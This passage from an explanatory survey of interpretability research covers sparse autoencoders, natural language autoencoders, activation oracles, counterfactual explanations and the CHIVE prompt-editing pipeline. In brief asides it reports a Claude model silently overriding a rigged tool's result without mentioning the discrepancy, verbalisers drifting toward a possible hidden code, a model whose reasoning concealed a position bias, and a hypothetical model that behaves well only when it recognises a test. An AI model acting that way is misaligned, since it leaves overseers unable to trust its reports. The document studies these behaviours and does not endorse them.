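A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few features. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and calculates an amount $f_i$ for each feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its amount and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

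$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

$W_e$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$ are all learned. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total amount of features the SAE uses, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Every direction has length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making its directions longer and its amounts smaller.

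Suppose an SAE with no offsets has learned three directions in a two-dimensional space, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and must reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6). It could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or 2.0 of the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2.8 for the first and 2.0 for the second, so the loss is lower with the third direction alone. Mixing all three doesn't lower it further. If the SAE uses an amount $t$ of the third direction and makes up the rest with the other two, the penalty is proportional to $2.8 - 0.4t$, which falls until $t$ reaches 2 and the other two amounts are zero.

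The same pressure shapes the directions during training. The SAE has a limited number of features, so it lowers its training loss most by using one for a pattern that occurs often in the activations. No one has to specify what the pattern means.

As a side effect, the penalty rewards the SAE for understating amounts. In the example above with $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when the third feature's amount is 1.9 rather than 2.0. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest amounts for each activation, setting the others to zero. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes this as a common design in recent work.

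Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096, or eight per neuron. Some features stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE described badly.

The team chose such a simple method partly because they worried that more powerful algorithms for finding sparse descriptions could recover features that the model itself has no way of reading. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary layer of a language model, so it should have about the same ability to separate features. Limiting the tool's power in this way reduces the risk of the dog-head problem, in which a tool does work that the network doesn't do.

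SAE training also doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check. They wanted to say when a feature is active, how it affects later computation, and whether the two are consistent. They also wanted the features to account for a large part of what the layer does. They found no single number that showed whether an SAE was working.

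A low loss shows that a description is economical, but not that the network treats each feature as a unit. If red things in the data were nearly always round, an SAE might reduce its penalty by learning one "red and round" feature even if the network handled colour and shape separately. Bricken and colleagues stay neutral on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features.

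### From features to labels

An SAE produces a set of numbered directions, called features. To find out what feature 2,017 responds to, someone has to look at the texts that activate it. Because there can be thousands or millions of features, researchers usually give this job to a language model.

In the basic procedure Peng and colleagues describe, the language model receives texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and names what the first group has in common. One feature of an SAE trained on news headlines was active on "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?" and on a headline about Baltimore clergy marching during riots. The model labelled it "Protests or actions of dissent".

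A language model can also score the label. It reads new texts and marks those that contain protests or dissent, without seeing the feature's activity. If the feature is active on most of the marked texts and few of the others, the label scores well.

The score depends heavily on which texts go into the test. Peng and colleagues note that a vague label can be enough to separate the strongest examples from random texts, while an overly narrow one can miss texts that activate the feature moderately. Some researchers instead have a language model write new texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. That doesn't settle how specific the label should be, and the field has no agreed way to decide.

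A label can also score well because of a correlation in the data. If every protest headline mentions a crowd, "protests" and "crowds" will score about equally well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that such a label may fail when the data change. They also point out that the SAE training loss doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the features. The researcher's concepts therefore enter only after training, through the labels.

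### Linking features into an account of one output

Labelled features show what a model may be representing, but not how it gets from a prompt to an answer. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps in between. Each node is a feature that was active on a particular prompt, and each link estimates how much one feature contributed to another or to the output.

In graphs like the one for the Dallas prompt, the stand-in model's features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activation it is given, while a transcoder takes an activation at one layer and predicts what the network computes at a later one. Its features therefore sit between an input and an output, so researchers can trace contributions through them. In an invented example, if a "Texas" feature is active at 2.0 and its connection to an "answer Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes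 1.0 to that feature.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to study a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, the first more than the second. This suggests that the model had worked out the answer itself and relied on that.

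*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why these graphs cover only one prompt each. When features overlap, the network's weights appear to connect many features that have no useful relationship. A graph of everything the model can do would have to separate those spurious connections from the real ones. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so most of the spurious connections drop out of the graph.

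Šekrst and Geld argue that a graph primarily explains the stand-in, and explains the original model only to the extent that the two compute in the same way. Matching outputs don't guarantee this, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Editing the original model's activations only partly solves this problem, because the edited features still come from the stand-in. Šekrst and Geld add that each graph takes a lot of human work, which makes the method hard to scale.

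### Descriptions in ordinary language

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces numbered features with text. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that nobody can directly grade a description of an activation because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The NLA instead grades a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

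Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two modified copies of the model they want to study:

- The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text. It reads a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents a token at the network's input. It then writes four or five short snippets.
- The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a final learned step that converts its output into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$.

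They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing the average gives an error of 10, and the NLA's error is 3. The FVE is then $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Unmodified copies of the model are a poor starting point. The verbaliser has not been trained on inputs where a middle-layer activation takes the place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far by listing the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They train the verbaliser to produce the summary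 from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

After that, training needs no more summaries. The verbaliser generates descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor predicts each activation from its description. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to produce descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor is trained on the same examples by ordinary regression. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

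This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers now also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its earlier style of writing. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

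Šekrst and Geld's main objection would apply even if the code were perfectly readable. They argue that a description can have enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some evidence of this gap between reconstruction and usefulness. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book had been written and which technique the model might be using on a maths problem. They suggest that the verbaliser may replace information that is useful to a reader with information that does more to reduce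 reconstruction error.

They also tried giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it report information that was clearer at earlier layers. A separate reward for accurate claims reduced false statements about the text, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. They now use it only for a short final stage.

Researchers can also use a description to design an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and edited it to refer to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one activation from the other, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something that affects the output, although the edit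 may have steered the model towards "mouse" without changing any plan.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors after the warm start. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so using an NLA on every token of a long conversation is impractical. Researchers can reuse an NLA, however, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that it still works on lightly retrained versions of the same model with little loss in FVE.

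### Readers that need known answers

Other tools that put activations into words are trained on questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept activations from another copy of the same model and answer questions about them. A user might supply three activations from a film review and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. The researchers scale the activation to match the size of the oracle's internal state at that position, then add it to that state.

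The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the model under study had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about those instructions. Others were existing classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

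The first two kinds need someone to know the right answer. This is easy when the answer is in the instructions or an existing dataset, but activations are usually harder to interpret in other cases. Before anyone suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 was representing an English-speaking user as a native Russian speaker, nobody could have labelled its activations that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the core limitation of supervised readers, which are trained on a narrow set of known cases in the hope that they will generalise. An NLA's output is checked against the activation itself, so any text can provide training data.

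The difference is one of degree. The oracle's word-prediction task needs no human labels, and the NLA's warm start depends on summaries from another model. Oracles can also go beyond their training. Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs recovered some facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with two standard training datasets and predicts that the largest future gains will come from better unsupervised tasks.

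Oracles also depend on the researcher during use, because someone has to ask the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask about Russian. The question can also hint at the answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly without signalling doubt. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed an oracle's score by up to 10% in either direction. An NLA gets the same prompt every time, so it has no such hint.

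### Entries nobody would have listed

Peng and colleagues accept that simpler methods usually do better than SAEs when the concept is known in advance. They argue that SAEs are still useful because the simpler methods can't produce a list of candidate concepts.

Olah hopes that a complete list of features would eventually support much stronger claims, such as that a model will never lie. Testing a few suspected causes of lying can't establish that, since there may be others. If every feature were listed, researchers could at least check them one by one. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and no existing method provides a complete list.

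The more modest claim is that a catalogue made without a list of concepts can contain entries that nobody would have thought to list. Peng and colleagues give examples from an SAE trained on numerical summaries of speeches in the US Congress. Its catalogue includes the national debt and tax cuts for the wealthy, which anyone planning to study those speeches would probably have listed, but it also has an entry for people named Katie or Kathryn.

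## The case for starting from behaviour and altered inputs

When an automated system rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know what would have got it approved. They can't record the system's activations, and a catalogue of its features wouldn't be much use to them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that a lender can answer the applicant's question without explaining how the system works. In the paper's example, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

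Wachter and colleagues were writing about European data protection law, where lawyers disagreed over whether people had a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. An explanation in terms of income can do all three. It also reveals very little about the system, which matters to companies that want to protect trade secrets or stop people gaming the decision.

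### The nearest input with a different output

Many changes to an application might get it approved, and most of them are larger than necessary. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the closest input that gets the desired output. If $f$ is the network, $x$ the original input, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance, the problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

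Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the input changes. In practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The method increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. It repeats the search from several random starting points because the different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

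An invented example shows how much depends on $d$. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two quantities, $a$ and $b$, as $2a + b - 5$, and approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ scores −2, so they need two more points to be approved.

Suppose we measure distance by adding up the absolute changes. A unit of $a$ adds two points and a unit of $b$ adds only one, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is to raise $a$ by 1, which gives $(2, 1)$. If we use straight-line distance instead, the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so it runs in the direction $(2, 1)$. A step of $t$ times that direction adds $5t$ points, so $t = 0.4$ and the applicant arrives at $(1.8, 1.4)$.

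| New input | Score | Sum of absolute changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| (1.8, 1.4) | 0 | 1.20 | **0.89** |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last row is not the nearest by either measure, but it can be by the one Wachter and colleagues recommend. They divide each change by the typical spread of that variable in the data (its median absolute deviation) before adding the changes up. If the spread is 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, raising $a$ by 1 adds 1 to the distance, while raising $b$ by 2 adds only 0.5, so the nearest approved applicant is $(1, 3)$.

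The lender could therefore tell the applicant to raise $a$, to raise $b$, or to raise both a little. All three are true of the same formula, so the choice of explanation depends partly on the distance measure. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes tends to give explanations that alter few variables. These are easier to communicate, but that is a reason to prefer them based on the listener's needs rather than on how the network works.

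The same thing happened with a real network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year grades. They searched for changes that would have given an average prediction to a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search raised the grade-point average to 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, and the exam score to 20.6. Grade-point averages vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grade-point average counted as a small distance. With their recommended distance, the search left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

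The network also took race as an input. For both black students in their table, the nearest counterfactual changed the student's race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. For the three white students, it left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to those predictions. In the lender's formula, for example, the explanation "raise $a$ by 1" leaves out $b$, although $b$ also affects the score.

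### When the nearest input looks like noise

This method works less well on photographs. The nearest image with a different label often looks identical to the original. Such an image is an *adversarial example*, one altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier confidently wrong. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that researchers had been making adversarial examples since 2014 by solving the same optimisation problem. They ask how the same calculation can explain a loan decision but only make an image classifier more puzzling.

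In a linear classifier, small changes to many pixels can add up to a different label. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, and that the total is 2 points short of the score for a different label. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.02 and lowering the others by 0.02 adds $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$ points. Each pixel changes by only 2% of the brightness range, which people would be unlikely to notice. Researchers disagree about whether this is why real networks have adversarial examples.

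Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". One difference they saw was that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers had changed the labels of most images by altering a single pixel. Such a change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it still doesn't explain anything.

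Wachter and colleagues also suggested that adversarial images fall slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying, because some adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed.

Their answer is that the two cases differ in what the inputs mean. An applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. The optimisation treats both as numbers. Browne and Swift conclude that researchers need to find meaningful units inside the network and state the counterfactual in those terms. In their invented example, an image would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Counterfactual explanations of images would then depend on the success of bottom-up research.

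Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different, since an adversarial example has to be misclassified. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have no adversarial examples, but it could still have counterfactuals. Starting from a 3, the search could return a similar-looking 9, which the classifier would correctly label as 9.

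Freiesleben also explains why searching for the nearest image with another label so often finds one that the classifier has mislabelled. Training images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and those from different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to be one the classifier never learned to handle. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) showed when popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and bounded how far apart their solutions can be when they are not.

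An adversarial example is still accurate evidence about the network, because the change altered the output. Freiesleben describes a view on which these changes exploit patterns that predict the label but people don't use. If so, an adversarial example points to something the network relies on, but in a form people can't understand. The objection is therefore about intelligibility. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) treats this as a requirement that a counterfactual image be plausible, in addition to changing the output (validity) and staying close to the original (proximity). Adversarial images often meet the other two requirements but aren't plausible.

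### Restricting the search to visible changes

One way to get plausible changes is to search the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, introduced one such method, StylEx. It uses StyleGAN2, a generator with thousands of internal settings called style coordinates. Changing one often changes a single visible property, such as the size of a cat's pupils, and the generator redraws the whole image to match.

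An ordinary generator isn't enough, because it learns what images look like without learning what the classifier responds to. A generator trained on photographs of retinas might never draw the signs of a particular disease, and no setting could then reveal that the classifier looks for them. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training:

1. An encoder compresses a real image $x$ into a short list of numbers.
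2. The generator receives that list together with the classifier's output on $x$, converts them into style coordinates and draws an image $x'$.
3. Training pushes $x'$ to look realistic, to resemble $x$, and to get the same output from the classifier.

The last of these uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

which is zero when the classifier $C$ gives both images the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. If the classifier relies on a small lesion and the generator leaves it out, the classifier's output changes and the loss rises.

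After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. To explain why a classifier labels an image "dog", it takes images labelled "cat", moves each coordinate up and down, and records how much the "dog" score rises. It picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats with the remaining images.

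The table gives invented results for four cats. The names are for the reader's benefit, since AttFind sees only numbered coordinates.

| Coordinate | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Pupil size | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Open mouth | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

AttFind picks ear shape first and sets aside cats 1 and 2. On the remaining cats, pupil size averages 0.5 and an open mouth averages 2, so it picks the mouth next. Taking the two highest averages over all the cats would have given ears and pupils, and left cat 3 unexplained.

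Including the classifier in training made a large difference on some tasks. The researchers measured the share of 1,000 images on which changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision. For retinas, the share was 100% with classifier-specific training and 0% without it, because the ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas. For diseased and healthy leaves, it rose from 58% to 91%. For faces, it hardly changed. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped the decision on only 25% of images, and it took 40 to reach 94%.

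They also tested whether people could recognise the changes. Participants watched two animations of one coordinate changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by guessing. When other participants described the top coordinate for a classifier of perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses".

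That is good evidence that the changes are meaningful to people, unlike those in adversarial examples. But the viewer supplies the word, as when someone labels a sparse autoencoder's feature. If a coordinate adds glasses and also slightly ages the skin, the classifier responds to both, while people may mention only the glasses. The search is also limited to properties the generator can draw.

StylEx explains what the classifier has learned, which may not be true of the world. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied it to eye photographs and chest X-rays and found some attributes that doctors hadn't known about. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues showed each attribute to a panel that included doctors and social scientists, and treated the panel's interpretations as hypotheses for further research. They note that the method isn't designed to infer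 causality. An edit can show that a visible property raises the classifier's prediction of a disease without showing that the property has anything to do with the disease.

Many newer methods replace StyleGAN2 with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. According to *FiRe* (2026), one of them, ACE, starts with an adversarial search and uses the diffusion model to turn the result into a more meaningful change. *Back to the Feature* (2025) criticises some of these methods for using a second classifier that is harder to fool to get cleaner edits, because the result then depends partly on a network other than the one being explained.

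### Explanations that predict the next answer

Part of this difficulty doesn't arise with text, because a person can read an edited prompt. But it is hard to say which of two rewritten prompts is nearer to the original, and a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Much of the research on language models therefore starts with an explanation and checks how well it predicts the model's answers to related prompts, instead of looking for the nearest counterfactual.

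Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, and were the first to measure it for free-form text explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

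The main measure, precision, is the share of related questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when those questions are more varied, since an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question isn't very useful.

The explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave of their own answers had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Precision didn't correlate with how factually correct and coherent people judged the explanations to be, which is a useful warning about any written explanation, even though those models are now old. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

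High precision doesn't show that an explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted the answers just as well without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests whether people and language models predict better after seeing the explanation.

### Investigating a behaviour by editing the prompt

These studies start with an explanation that someone already has. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline that also finds the behaviour and proposes the explanation. All four authors had worked on activation oracles, and they built the pipeline partly to test tools of that kind. They call it CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

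1. **Sample.** The pipeline runs the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
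3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. It also checks that each edit changed what the investigator said it changed.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, and a separate model answers it for each response. The investigator therefore can't redefine the behaviour partway through to suit a favourite hypothesis.

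In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's `randomNum(max, min)` function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds the result down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, often after working through the steps correctly.

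The parameter names are misleading, since `max` isn't the maximum. When the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the script alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. It then tried other edits:

| Prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Renamed to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
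| Renamed to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Renamed to `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The error is common only when both names suggest the ends of a range. The names `upper` and `lower` also cause it more than half the time, so `max` and `min` aren't essential. The rest of the script seems to make little difference.

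With 30 responses per prompt, the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance, such as the two-response gap between 87% and 93%. The fall from 26 responses to 1 is far too large to be chance. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this noise when they turn experiments into test questions. They count an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference only if it moves by 15 or less.

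The investigator's written conclusions are less reliable than its measurements. The investigator used the bug-finding request to reject the idea that Gemma had noticed the problem and was too polite to mention it. That may be right, but the request also halved the error rate, so the request matters more than you would think from the heading "refuted". Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they use only the measured results as ground truth.

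### Causes that anyone can check

Unlike a probe, an edited prompt gives causal evidence about inputs. If renaming the parameters makes the error disappear, the names affect Gemma's answer. The investigator chose the edit, so an accidental correlation in the data can't account for the result.

Each edit has to change only one thing. Removing a paragraph from a prompt, for instance, also makes the prompt shorter. Karvonen and colleagues checked their edits with a judge model and removed from their test set the roughly 10% that it flagged as changing more than one factor.

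This kind of evidence can also correct a model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, an effect of position that the reasoning did not reveal.

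None of these experiments needs access to the network's internals. Even the small network that predicted law students' grades had 941 weights, and Wachter and colleagues doubt that a person could ever hold in mind a meaningful account of a large network's logic. Some searches for counterfactuals do use internal access, because the network's gradients make it much faster to calculate which way to change an input. But checking a counterfactual only requires submitting the new input and looking at the output.

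For the same reason, other people can repeat the experiments. In CHIVE, a second agent received a description of each edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and made the change in its own way. It reproduced about 90% of the results, so most of them don't depend on one particular wording. A full investigation costs one or two dollars, and Karvonen and colleagues have published their code and data. But repeating an experiment requires the same version of the model, which is easier to get with an open model like Gemma than with one that a company can update or withdraw.

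### Different computations, same answers

Altered inputs show which properties of the input matter, but not what computation uses them. The addition network, for instance, gives the same sums whichever pair it adds first, so altered inputs alone can't reveal the order.

The `randomNum` case has the same gap. Gemma might work out the correct range and then replace it with one suggested by the names, or it might go straight from the names to a familiar phrase without ever working out the range. Either would fit the drop from 26 errors to 1. According to the investigator's report, the names override the model's reasoning, which favours the first account, but none of the investigator's edits tested that. Karvonen and colleagues say explicitly that their explanations cover only behaviour, not the model's internal computation or the training data behind it.

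A user can avoid the mistake by renaming the parameters. A developer who wants to remove the mistake from the model might need to know which account is right, because training a model to calculate the range differs from training it to rely on a calculation it has already made.

For some questions, there may be no suitable edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, but doesn't say so in its response. A researcher could remove the clues that make the prompt look like a test, but that might also change the task, and the researcher may not know all the clues.

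## Can a wrong hypothesis pass its test?

A hypothesis can be partly wrong and still pass both a probe and an intervention. In the best-documented case, which involves a network that learned the board game Othello, a second study corrected the first.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from the moves of 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that started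 with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%.

The researchers suspected that the model was keeping track of the board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers then tried probes with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in non-linear ways. The error fell to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained copy.

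Li and colleagues then intervened on the activations, adjusting them until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the model represents the board, that it uses this representation to choose moves, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

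Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They compared the probes' best accuracy at any layer:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
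|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Algebra explains the pattern. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then $c = m \times t$, with $+1$ for black. If the activations hold $m$ and $t$ in separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form $am + bt + d$. It needs a positive score for the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and a negative one for the two white cases, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. This is impossible, because each pair of scores adds up to $2d$, which would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ by $t$. Like the probe that seemed to find a dog-head detector, it probably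 carried out a step that the network had not.

The first hypothesis was therefore right that the model tracks the board and uses it, but wrong about which variable the model stores, and so about the form of the representation. The intervention couldn't reveal this mistake because, on any given turn, changing a white disc to black is the same edit as changing "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, so both hypotheses predict the same new legal moves. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method.

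Better evidence for the new labels is that some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules also support these labels, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are yours, not on their colour.

The corrected hypothesis is still incomplete. If the model always worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the moves are often readable first. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the model may use the board alongside some simpler method.

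*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. It trained them further on small sets of randomly generated outputs, then checked whether they responded alike to different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71. Models trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. These results concern how models learn, so they don't refute the earlier intervention results, but they suggest that the probes weren't enough to show that the model had learned the board.

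### Controls for probes and concept images

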